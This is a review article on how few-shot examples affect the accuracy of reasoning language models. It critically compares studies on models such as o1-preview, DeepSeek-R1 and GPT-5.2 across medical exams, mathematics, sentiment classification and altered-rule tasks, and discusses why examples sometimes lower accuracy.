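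A cost comparison should include both input and output tokens. Examples add input tokens to every request, while providers generally charge for reasoning tokens as output, which costs more per token. Three short examples that save 1,000 reasoning tokens may therefore make a request cheaper, but three full reasoning traces will often make it more expensive. If the examples are the same in every request, discounts for repeated prompt text reduce the added cost.

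A test of examples should count format errors separately from wrong answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), one model reasoning in Greek failed to write the answer line that the grader looks for 70% of the time, and further training on the format reduced this to 26%. It helps to report one score from a strict grader and another from a lenient one that accepts any clear answer. If examples improve only the strict score, they have taught the model the format.

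Examples may do harm by leading the model to copy from them. A simple measure of copying is the share of eight-word sequences in a response that also occur in the examples. Some overlap is inevitable because mathematical solutions reuse stock phrases, so the tester should compare zero-shot responses with the same examples as a baseline. The tester should also count wrong answers that match the answer to one of the examples. If the last example ends in 12 and the model keeps answering 12 to unrelated problems, that example is fairly clearly the cause. When a provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, the check can cover only the visible text.

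## Experiments in which examples lowered accuracy

The earliest systematic test of examples on a reasoning model dates from November 2024, two months before DeepSeek's warning about R1. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* reports that five examples lowered the accuracy of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on four of six medical exams, mostly by about a point or less. Wang and colleagues later measured losses of up to 35 points in small models with long reasoning traces in their prompts. A 2026 test of GPT-5.2 found a large loss in economics and an almost equally large gain in geoscience.

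### Five examples on medical exams

The Microsoft researchers had earlier had great success with examples. In 2023 they developed Medprompt, a prompting method that raised GPT-4's accuracy on medical questions without any fine-tuning. They tested it on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and GPT-4's score rose with each part they added:

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Accuracy on MedQA |
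|---|---|
| No examples | 81.7% |
| Random examples | 83.9% |
| Random examples with chain of thought | 87.3% |
| Retrieved examples with chain of thought | 88.4% |
| The same, with a vote over several answers | 90.2% |

GPT-4 itself, rather than doctors, wrote the chains of thought in the examples. The last step, called ensembling, asks the model each question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. Shuffling the options keeps a bias towards option A, for example, from deciding the vote.

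Examples and their chains of thought account for 6.7 of the 8.5 points gained. Adding the chain of thought produced the largest single gain, 3.4 points, but an instruction to reason before answering might have achieved part of that without examples.

With a plain prompt (one sentence of introduction, then the question), o1-preview scored 94.9% on MedQA, well above GPT-4 with the whole of Medprompt. The researchers then tried parts of the method on the new model. They also wrote a tailored prompt, which described the task at more length, told the model to think deeply and asked for only the letter of the answer. In this table, the last three columns give the change from the plain prompt in percentage points:

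| Exam | Plain prompt | Tailored prompt | 5 random examples | 5 retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 95.6% | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 94.6% | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| MedMCQA | 81.4% | +0.9 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| MedQA | 94.9% | +0.2 | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| US licensing exam, sample questions | 94.0% | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| US licensing exam, self-assessment | 91.8% | +0.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

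The losses are small and vary by exam. Random examples lowered the score on four exams, raised it on one and left one unchanged, for an average loss of about 0.5 points. Retrieved examples lowered it on the same four and raised it on the other two. Microsoft reports that retrieved examples lowered the average score from 94.2% to 93.7%, but those averages match the exam scores only if MedMCQA, where retrieved examples helped most, is left out. Over all six exams, the average loss is about 0.2 points.

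Retrieved examples lowered accuracy most clearly on MedQA, by 2.2 points, or 28 questions. The standard error is about 0.6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even with twelve comparisons in the table. The drop is also large compared with the effect of other prompt changes. When told to answer as quickly as possible, o1-preview still scored 94.3% on MedQA, compared with 92.7% with retrieved examples. Many of the other differences in the table are small enough to be noise.

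Retrieved examples had improved GPT-4's accuracy on MedQA, but they lowered o1-preview's accuracy more than random examples did. The two results are not directly comparable because GPT-4's retrieved examples included a chain of thought and o1-preview's gave only answers. The researchers did not report o1-preview's results with the kind of example that had helped GPT-4 most.

The tailored prompt did not lower the score on any exam. It scored higher than random examples on all six and higher than retrieved examples on five, which fits DeepSeek's later advice to describe the task instead of giving examples. Multiple-choice exams suit that advice because one sentence can specify the whole output format. The examples also had little room to raise scores, since o1-preview was already getting all but about 65 questions right on MedQA.

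This experiment is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced o1-preview several times. OpenAI also kept the model's reasoning hidden, so the researchers could not see what the examples had changed. The results show that examples that help one model can hurt its successor on the same exam. They give much less support to the claim that examples consistently harm a reasoning model, since scores on the Japanese exam rose with both kinds of examples.

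### Reasoning traces as demonstrations

One objection to a result like this is that the examples were poor and better ones would remove the loss. Answer-only examples may lead a model to skip its reasoning. Short human-written solutions may be little better, because benchmark designers often wrote them for weaker models, and a reasoning model can write a more careful solution by itself.

Wang and colleagues tested this in September 2025 by using demonstrations that R1 had written. Their source was OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of about 114,000 problems in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, with R1's reasoning traces and solutions. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from the collection and put them in the prompt with their full traces. The test questions came from AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. The two R1-distilled models had 7 and 32 billion parameters,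 and the other three were small Qwen3 models. (The paper gives the sizes of two of these as 1.5 and 3 billion, which Qwen3 does not come in. Its later experiments use the 1.7-billion version.)

Accuracy fell for every model on both test sets, and it fell further as the number of demonstrations grew:

| Test set | Loss with one demonstration | Loss with three |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6 to 16 points | up to 35 points |
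| GPQA Diamond | 1 to 5 points | 4 to 8 points |

The objection that the examples were poor does not fit these results well. The demonstrations contained long, detailed reasoning about similar problems, written by a stronger model than the ones being tested. The two distilled models were also familiar with the style, because DeepSeek had trained them on R1's traces. If a mismatch between the examples and the model's own way of reasoning were the whole problem, these two should have been mostly unaffected, but the 32-billion-parameter model lost accuracy too.

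However, a well-written demonstration can be a poor choice for a particular question. The retrieval system matched problems with similar text, but two problems about the digits 1 to 8 may need quite different methods. Wang and colleagues describe cases in which the model copied steps from such a near match. Their result therefore rules out careless or missing reasoning as the only cause of harm, but it does not rule out a bad match between problems. They did not test random traces for comparison, which would have helped to separate the two.

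#### How much the numbers can bear

On AIME 2025, a loss of 6 points is about two questions out of 30, and a loss of 16 points is about five. The standard error of a single run is around 9 points. Wang and colleagues averaged five runs, but with so few questions, the smaller losses would still be weak evidence on their own. Accuracy fell in all ten combinations of model and test set, which is more convincing, although the ten results are not independent because all five models were tested on the same questions and had access to the same demonstrations.

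The GPQA Diamond results come from more questions (198), but the losses are smaller, and one percentage point is about two questions. Most of the individual losses with one demonstration could be due to chance, but the largest loss with three demonstrations probably isn't.

In the paper's main experiments, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% on AIME 2025 without demonstrations, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.0%. The largest loss, 35 points, would have left them with 7% and 1%. Either that loss belongs to one of the stronger models, or three demonstrations made a small model fail almost completely.

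Part of that loss may come from limited context rather than from how the models used the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues capped the context at 32,000 tokens. An AIME demonstration averaged almost 6,900 tokens with its final solution, so three of them left the model about 11,000 for its own work, far less than Qwen3-1.7B usually needs for such problems. Some traces were much longer, up to 13,813 tokens, and three of that length would not fit at all.

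GPQA traces averaged only 2,994 tokens, so three of them leave more than 20,000 for the response. If the limit cut off many responses, we would expect very large losses on AIME and modest ones on GPQA, which is the pattern observed. The limit is less likely to explain the loss from a single AIME demonstration, which leaves about 25,000 tokens, though even that may be too few for the hardest problems. Wang and colleagues do not report how many responses reached the limit. They warn that very long contexts may confuse a model, so they use only one demonstration in their proposed remedy.

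The experiment also had no control with irrelevant text of the same length. Because its five models were all distilled, the results don't show whether reinforcement learning contributes to the drop in accuracy. Small models may also be worse than large ones at separating a demonstration from the question. The study also tested two closed models, GPT-4.1 and o1-mini, but reports their scores only with zero-shot prompting and the proposed remedy, not with plain demonstrations.

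### A loss in economics and a gain in geoscience

Experiments on more recent models have had more mixed results. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 60 tasks, twelve in each of five subjects. In every task, the model has to work out hidden quantities from some measurements and then predict something else. In one physics task, it receives temperature readings from a cooling object. It has to work out the temperature of the surroundings and the rate of cooling, then use Newton's law of cooling to calculate when the object will reach 30°C.

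The researchers generated 50 versions of each task with different numbers and ran each version with and without ten examples, for a total of 6,000 trials. Both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. The examples used the same formula as the test question, so all of them were correct and relevant, but they showed only the measurements and the answer. In further runs, the examples also included full derivations, either for other tasks in the same subject or for the task being tested:

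| Subject | No examples | Answers only | Worked, other tasks | Worked, same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 99.7% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 85.6% | 99.4% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 69.2% | 99.2% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |

Answer-only examples lowered overall accuracy across the five subjects from 73.2% to 71.8%. The loss is small only because a large drop in economics was nearly offset by a large gain in geoscience. Most of the drop in economics came with the first example. Accuracy there was 76.4% with one example, 74.7% with five and 74.2% with twenty.

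Worked examples from other tasks recovered only part of the accuracy lost in economics. Like the R1 traces, they suggest that adding reasoning to a demonstration is not enough to make it harmless. But worked examples of the same task raised accuracy to nearly 100% in every subject. Jang and colleagues treat this result as a reference point because the model could copy the procedure, and they wanted to test whether it could recall the formula. These examples would still be useful to someone who only needs correct answers.

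One of the economics tasks shows how correct examples can lead a model to a wrong answer. Two firms compete in a market, and the model has to calculate the consumer surplus, which is the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what they pay. Without examples, GPT-5.2 derived the formula and got the right answer, 1,481.5. With examples, it correctly calculated that the firms would sell 66.7 units, but then estimated the surplus from two examples with similar quantities. The surplus was 1,216.5 at 60 units and 1,706.5 at 70, so the model drew a straight line between them and answered 1,544.8. This was wrong because the surplus also depends on the slope of the demand curve, which differed between the two examples.

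To see how common this was, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the solutions by method. It agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100. GPT-5.2 relied on a known formula in every economics trial without examples, but in only 80.3% of trials with ten examples. The share fell by 6 to 20 points in all five subjects, including those where accuracy barely changed. The change of method explains only about half of the loss in economics, because even when GPT-5.2 used the formula, its accuracy was 78.2% with examples and 88.3% without. Telling the model not to fit patterns from the examples did not help, and its accuracy in economics was 69.2% with that instruction.

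In geoscience, GPT-5.2 often used the right law but misread a convention in the question. One task asks how long a particle takes to settle after the water depth shifts. The model tended to subtract the shift when it should have added it. The examples showed that the shift should be added, and accuracy rose from 26% to 100%.

A few such tasks strongly influence the averages, because each subject has only twelve tasks, despite having 600 trials per prompt. On the worst-affected economics task, accuracy fell from 76% to 14%. When Jang and colleagues treated each task as a separate small study, they estimated the loss in economics at 12.8 points, with a 95% interval from 6.6 to 19.0. The gain in geoscience was 13.1 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 25.2, and the loss in chemistry was no longer significant. Without the two most extreme tasks in each subject, economics still lost 9.2 points,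 while the gain in geoscience shrank to 4.6.

Three other models also lost accuracy in economics and gained it in geoscience. With ten answer-only examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 100% to 93.1% in economics and rose from 75.0% to 90.3% in geoscience. The other two, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, are not reasoning models, so the harm in economics does not depend on reasoning training.

It is less clear how far the study's results apply to models that reason at length. Users can run both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off, and a requested step-by-step answer is usually much shorter than a reasoning trace. With more time to check its work, GPT-5.2 might use the formula instead of drawing a straight line between two examples. Jang and colleagues leave open whether much more computation at answer time would remove the effect.

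### Other tests of R1, GPT-5 and mathematics models

DeepSeek's warning was about R1, which Wang and colleagues used only as a source of demonstrations. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of R1, R1-0528, on a deliberately simple task. The model reads the commentary on a football penalty shoot-out and names the winner under altered rules. For example, a team might score by missing the net or win by having the fewest points. Without examples, R1-0528 answered every question correctly. With three solved examples that followed the same rules, its accuracy fell to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules.

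Albright and colleagues ran the zero-shot test on all their questions, but for the few-shot prompts they drew both the examples and the test questions from the half that the models had most often got wrong. This makes examples look more harmful than they are for any model that struggled with those questions. It matters less for R1-0528, which had made no mistakes without examples, but that also means examples could not have raised its score. With 100 prompts for each set of rules, a fall to 98% could easily be chance, but a fall to 88% almost certainly is not. The result gives DeepSeek's claim some direct support, although counting penalties is very different from the work people use reasoning models for.

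GPT-5 hardly reacted to examples in another 2026 experiment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* is about predicting which of two research ideas will turn out better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) compares zero-shot prompts with prompts containing three fixed examples, one from each level of difficulty:

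| GPT-5's reasoning effort | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.65% | 57.89% |
| Medium | 59.61% | 59.03% |
| High | 61.10% | 60.41% |

The changes in the table are all under one point, which is too small to show that examples become harmful as a model reasons more, unless the test set is very large. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high changed accuracy more than adding examples did, whether or not the prompt included them.

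*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), unlike the experiments above, used short solutions written by people, taken from the training portion of GSM8K. Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 83.8% on GSM8K without examples and at most 74.1% with them. A Qwen model scored 88.6% without examples and at most 83.4% with them. Accuracy fell with every method of extracting the answers, so a single faulty grader is an unlikely cause. Chance is also unlikely, because GSM8K is large.

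*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* calls the two models "reasoning-specialized" in one place and instruction-tuned in another. Mathstral, at least, does not write a long reasoning trace before it answers, so its drop in accuracy is only indirect evidence about models that do. The drop does show that human-written steps can lower the accuracy of a model that already solves most of the problems in its own way, even if it has not had the kind of training that produced R1.

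## Experiments in which examples helped or changed nothing

Two of the distilled models that lost accuracy with examples in Wang and colleagues' tests had gained accuracy in an earlier experiment that used shorter examples. Examples have also improved R1's sorting of product reviews, and GPT-5 failed almost completely at arithmetic with altered rules when it had no examples. These results show that examples don't always harm reasoning models. How strongly each result supports using examples depends mainly on how good the zero-shot prompt in the comparison was.

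### Large gains over a weak prompt

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, set out to check DeepSeek's warning. They tested five distilled R1 models and two community-built reasoning models on six sets of mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to AIME 2024. Each model saw either the bare question, the question with the instruction "Let's think step by step", or the question after five examples with short worked solutions. These are the distilled models' scores on the easiest and hardest kinds of problem:

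| Parameters | GSM8K, bare | GSM8K, instruction | GSM8K, 5 examples | AIME, bare | AIME, instruction | AIME, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.7% | 32.8% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 7 billion | 35.7% | 69.6% | 81.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 78.2% | 79.4% | 69.1% | 36.7% | 3.3% | 23.3% |
| 14 billion | 82.9% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 33.0% |
| 32 billion | 82.7% | 92.0% | 83.2% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% |

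Across the 30 combinations of distilled model and test, prompts with five examples scored higher than the bare question in 26 and higher than the step-by-step instruction in 23. Ge and colleagues conclude that large models gain little on easy problems and a lot on hard ones, while small models show the reverse. The largest model fits this pattern well, with gains of 0.5 points on GSM8K and 33 on AIME. The smallest fits it less well, because it solved only one more AIME problem but gained 41 points on MATH, which the researchers count as a hard test.

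However, the scores without examples are far too low. DeepSeek measured 72.6% on AIME 2024 for the same 32-billion-parameter model that scored 10.0% here. Wang and colleagues measured 42.0% on the 2025 exam for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 6.7% here on the 2024 exam. Even the largest model's best few-shot score, 56.7%, is well below DeepSeek's figure. The examples restored part of an ability that the bare prompt had suppressed.

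The bare prompt consisted of the word "Question:", the problem and the word "Answer:". On MATH, many responses to it contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, as one might expect from a prompt that seems to call for only the answer. Other responses were far too long. Ge and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes models more likely to get stuck repeating themselves, and capped responses at 2,048 tokens on the three easiest tests, which penalises long traces. With five examples, the correct responses on MATH clustered around 100 tokens of reasoning, which the researchers attribute to imitation of the examples. The examples therefore replaced a broken reasoning trace with a short, ordinary chain of thought, rather than improving one that already worked.

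The 8-billion-parameter model's results support this reading. It had by far the best AIME score when given only the question, and five examples lowered its accuracy on four of the six tests. It was also the only distilled model built on Llama, and its prompt used "User:" and "Assistant:" instead of "Question:" and "Answer:", which may have been closer to its training format.

Ge and colleagues also tested four of the models on AIME with different numbers of examples. The largest model scored 56.7% with one example, 40.0% with two, 30.0% with three and 43.3% with five. One example was also best for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, and the 7-billion-parameter model did equally well with one and four. They therefore recommend a single example. But each score comes from one run on 30 questions, and the largest model's gap between one example and five is four questions. The dip at two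 and three examples and the partial recovery at five could easily reflect which examples happened to come second and third.

#### Fewer reflections

Ge and colleagues attribute the gains to less overthinking, meaning rechecking that uses tokens without improving the answer. They counted reflections, such as sentences that begin with "Wait". On AIME, five examples reduced the average number of reflections per problem from 838 to 90 for the smallest model, and from 414 to fewer than 3 for the largest, whose accuracy rose.

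With a cap of 32,768 tokens, a response can contain 838 reflections only if one occurs about every 39 tokens, which looks more like a loop than excessive care. Cutting the reflections was also not enough to raise accuracy. The step-by-step instruction reduced them from 435 to 6 for the 7-billion-parameter model, but its AIME score stayed at 6.7%. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports both shorter reasoning traces and lower accuracy when prompts contain additional text.

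To find where the reflections came from, Ge and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences how the model processes the current one. They gave the distilled 8-billion-parameter model and an ordinary Llama model of the same size a sentence in which the writer decides to double-check a problem. In both layers they examined, the distilled model put more weight on "Wait" and "double-check" than the Llama model did. They infer that training had overfitted the distilled model to such words and that worked examples counteract this.

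The first inference is plausible, since the model had learned from traces full of these words. The second goes beyond the evidence, because no demonstrations came before the sentence. The analysis also used the model that examples harmed most often. With the bare prompt, that model reflected less on AIME than the others did, about 60 times per problem.

### No gain over a good zero-shot prompt

Cheng and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which the prompts with and without examples both asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer. However, they tested instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, rather than reasoning models. Most were from the Qwen2.5 family. The researchers caution that models like R1 may behave differently.

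When a faulty grader took the last number in each response as the answer, Qwen2.5-72B scored 91.6% on GSM8K without examples and 95.8% with eight. When the grader used the boxed answer instead, the score without examples was also 95.8%, so the examples' whole advantage had come from formatting. On MATH, the model scored 81.6% without examples and 81.3% with them.

Cheng and colleagues also tested which parts of the examples raised scores under the original grader. They blanked out first the question, then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing phrase that introduces the answer. Scores fell at each stage. With only the closing phrase left, they were still above the zero-shot level, and with everything blanked out they returned to it.

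Better examples made little difference. The researchers tried seven ways of choosing eight examples from the training data, including random choice, similarity to the question and a preference for long solutions. For the strong models, most results were equal to or below zero-shot, and when the researchers varied the number of examples on GSM8K, the few gains were around 0.2 points. They then used solutions written by R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, as examples. These usually worked better than the ordinary examples but gave no consistent gain, although six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max raised Qwen2.5-72B above its zero-shot score on MATH.

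#### Whether the models ignore the examples

In most cases, accuracy also barely changed when Cheng and colleagues masked half the tokens in the examples, masked all the text or shuffled the words. They conclude that strong models largely ignore worked examples, citing as further evidence that Qwen2.5-7B gave the examples little attention while it wrote its answer.

The attention map is weak evidence. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.02) between the share of attention that open models gave to their examples in a news classification task and how much the examples helped. This result does not cover working reasoning models either, because Ovcharov switched off the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models and the study's one R1 model gave invalid answers.

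Cheng and colleagues' own results also show that "ignore" is too strong a word. Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with and without examples because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It got 91 questions wrong both times, 92 only without examples and 91 only with them, so the examples changed the outcome on 183 of the 1,319 questions.

On other tests, the examples sharply reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 8.6% on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, and from 84.6% to 48.6% on a test of common sense. Cheng and colleagues saw repetitive and illogical responses. Many responses to the law school questions probably contained no usable answer, because random guessing among the five options would give 20%. These drops indicate that the model was not ignoring its examples.

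Older and weaker models benefited from examples. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B gained accuracy even with the corrected grader. So did Qwen2.5-72B before instruction tuning, which rose from 70.6% to 75.8% on MATH. Cheng and colleagues suspect that newer models already learned in training what the examples show. If so, short worked examples should help a reasoning model even less, but their experiments do not test this. The closest result for a reasoning model comes from *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, where three examples changed GPT-5's accuracy by less than a point.

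### R1 with up to 50 examples

The clearest evidence against DeepSeek's statement concerns R1 itself. Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, had it sort 551 Amazon reviews into five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The examples were randomly chosen reviews with their labels and no reasoning. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Number of examples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
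|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 76.8% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 91.3% | 86.6% | 82.6% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 65.0% | 69.5% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 75.5% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 58.4% | 57.2% | 64.6% | 69.3% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Distilled, 8 billion | 54.5% | 51.0% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 66.8% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 68.8% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 81.7% |

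R1 did better with examples than without them at every number of examples tested, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" its performance. DeepSeek's narrower remark that the chain of thought in examples may hurt R1 is compatible with these results, because these examples contained no chain of thought.

The gain of 14.5 points at 30 examples is much too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of each score is under 2 points. The results are weaker evidence that 30 is the best number, because Huang and Wang drew one set of examples for each number and gave the same set to all the models. R1 and two of the distilled models all peaked at 30, so that set may have been a good one. Picking the best number after seeing the test scores also makes the peak look higher than it would on a new set of reviews.

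The two smallest distilled models and GPT-4o scored slightly lower with five examples than with none, but all three had passed their zero-shot scores by the time they were given 20 examples. A test that stopped at five would have suggested that examples harm these models.

The task helps explain why R1 gained so much. The zero-shot prompt named the five classes but did not define the boundary between "positive" and "strongly positive", and the labels are not always what a reader would expect. One reviewer praises a memory card's storage but feels "duped" about its price. The correct label is "strongly positive", but R1 answered "negative". In its reasoning about another review, from a customer whose faulty card had been replaced, R1 looked for similar complaints in the examples and compared their labels. Defining each class in the prompt, as DeepSeek advises, might have produced part of the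 same gain, but Huang and Wang did not test this.

Examples also helped GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, recognise expressions such as "take a walk", in which the verb carries little meaning. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026), the model scored 84.4% with a few-shot prompt, which largely stopped it from answering "no" to everything. But examples can also make classification worse. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4's score on a yes-or-no question about contract clauses fell from 92.9% to 53.9% when the prompt included examples, because the model then answered "yes" almost every time.

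### When only the examples contain the rule

Some tasks are impossible without examples. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MatheMagic*, took simple sums and changed the rules of arithmetic. A plus sign might mean multiplication, for instance, or every result might be 5 too high, so that 123 + 10 = 138. There were nine kinds of change and five test sets of 405 problems each. In the main experiment, the model had to work out the rule from solved sums:

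| Number of examples | GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 18.9% | 19.8% |
| 8 | 73.7% | 61.5% | 40.9% |
| 64 | 83.8% | 64.3% | 46.9% |
| 512 | 87.7% | 65.3% | 51.3% |

The zero-shot scores reflect coincidences, such as 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 having the same result. Excluding problems with such coincidences, no model scored above 0.4% zero-shot. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, the two reasoning models, gained more from eight examples than Qwen2.5-72B did from 512. Evidently, these models can still learn from a prompt after reasoning training.

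GPT-5 scored 83.7% when given the rule in words and no examples, nearly as high as with 64 examples. Qwen2.5-72B scored 81.7% with the rule alone, much higher than with examples. The experiment therefore supports using examples mainly for rules that the user cannot put into words. It covers only short sums, so it provides little evidence about long problems.

A single example often fits several rules. If the example is 2 + 3 = 6, the plus sign could mean multiplication, or every result could be 1 too high. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's wrong answers followed from some other rule that fitted all the examples. Counting such answers as correct would have raised its score by up to 59 points with one example, but by almost nothing with 16 or more.

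### Dozens of worked examples

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models between 16 and 128 examples, far more than the handful in most prompts. Each example used the short solution that came with the test collection. The reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B solved more mathematics problems as the number of examples grew, while Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, got worse. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on number theory rose from 86.3% with 16 examples to 91.2% with 128, averaged over five orderings of the examples.

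With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2's score on questions about detective novels rose from 80.5% to 85.7%, while Qwen3-14B's fell from 76.0% to 72.7%. On geometry, GPT-5.2's score stayed at about 76%.

Chung and colleagues report no zero-shot scores, so their results do not show that 128 examples are better than none. The results are also consistent with the losses that Wang and colleagues found with one to three examples, because accuracy could fall with the first few examples and recover with more, as it did for the small distilled models in the review task.

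The study also tested whether the worked steps matter. Chung and colleagues kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference on geometry. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 2.5 points and Qwen3-8B's by 1.3, or about twelve and six problems. The researchers take this as evidence that the models absorb the procedures in the examples. But Qwen3-8B still gained 8.1 points from the extra examples when the solutions were wrong, compared with 9.4 when they were right. Most of its improvement must have come from something else, such as the questions and answers themselves.

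### The results by task, model and kind of example

| Study | Models | Task | Examples | Effect compared with zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Distilled R1 models | Mathematics | 1 to 5, short steps | Large gains over a poor prompt, with losses for one model |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mostly Qwen2.5, not reasoning models | Mathematics | Up to 8, short steps or model-written | None for strong models, gains for weak ones |
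| Huang and Wang | R1 and distilled models | Review sentiment | 5 to 50, answers only | Gains of 3 to 15 points for R1 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | GPT-5 and others | Altered arithmetic | 8 to 512 solved sums | Gains of 54 to 68 points for GPT-5 |
| Chung and colleagues | R1, QwQ, Qwen3, GPT-5.2 | Mathematics, detective novels | 16 to 128, short steps | Unknown |

The effect of examples depends more on the task than on anything else. The large, reliable gains come from tasks in which the zero-shot prompt left out something the model needed, such as the boundary between two labels or the meaning of a plus sign. In the penalty shoot-out test by Albright and colleagues, a later version of R1 answered everything correctly without examples, so the prompt must already have contained all the necessary information, and adding examples made the results worse. Even similar-looking tasks can differ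 a lot. In Ovcharov's experiments, examples added an average of 24 points when models sorted news by topic, but only 3.4 when they predicted the outcomes of court cases.

A model's size does not reliably predict how much examples help. In the review task, the largest gains for R1 and its distilled versions ranged from 11 to 19 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model gained more than smaller and larger ones. Reasoning training does not reliably predict whether examples help, either. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that Llama 4 Scout, which is not a reasoning model, did best with no examples.

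Answer-only examples produced the clearest gains in reasoning models. Short worked solutions helped distilled models recover from a poor prompt, but none of these studies shows them beating a good zero-shot prompt on a reasoning model. None of the studies tests long reasoning traces on a reasoning model either. Cheng and colleagues used R1's solutions only with ordinary models, so nothing here contradicts the losses that Wang and colleagues measured with full traces.

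The best number of examples varied across experiments. It was one on AIME and 30 for R1 in the review task, while in altered arithmetic GPT-5 improved little after about 32. Small numbers are the most suspect, because many of the losses occurred with five examples or fewer, which is also how many most people use.

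## Why examples can lower accuracy

Researchers have proposed that these losses occur because a model may copy from a demonstration, lose track of the question in a long prompt, imitate reasoning that is worse than its own, or follow an example that contradicts the instructions. It may also do worse because its training prompts never contained examples. Copying has the best evidence, especially the cases in which a model answers a demonstration's question instead of the user's. Most of these problems also occur in models that do not write long reasoning traces, so reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the whole cause.

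### Copying and failed transfer

Wang and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses in their experiments to two kinds of mistake. In what they call semantic misleading, a demonstration resembles the question so closely that the model treats the two as the same problem and copies steps from the demonstration's solution. In a strategy transfer failure, the demonstration contains a useful method, but the model misses or misapplies it.

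#### Two places where a demonstration can do harm

A reasoning model writes a trace and then an answer, and demonstrations in the prompt can influence both. Wang and colleagues express this as

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

where x is the question, D is the set of demonstrations, z is the reasoning trace and y is the final answer. The vertical bar means "given".

- p(y, z | x, D) is the probability that the model writes this trace and then this answer, given the question and the demonstrations.
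- p(z | x, D) is the probability of the trace. If the demonstrations lead the model into a bad line of reasoning, good traces become less likely.
- p(y | x, z, D) is the probability of the answer once the trace exists. The demonstrations are still in the prompt at this point, so the model could reason well and then give an answer copied from one of them.

This formula holds for any model that reasons before it answers, whether or not examples help it, and it is useful because it separates the two stages. Suppose that without examples, 60% of a model's traces reach the right answer, and the model always reports the answer it has reached. With examples, only 50% of traces reach the right answer, and the model reports a different answer after 10% of those. If the other traces never lead to a right answer, accuracy falls from 60% to 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Removing the examples after the trace would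 raise accuracy to 50%, but not to 60%.

#### The digits 1 to 8

In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, the demonstration problem is to find the smallest difference between two four-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8. Its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to around 18. The test question, from AIME 2025, also involves the digits 1 to 8, but the task is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit once and are divisible by 22. The model carried over the split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues call this a copied step that ignores the real requirements, which are that the last digit is even and that the difference between the two sums is a multiple of 11.

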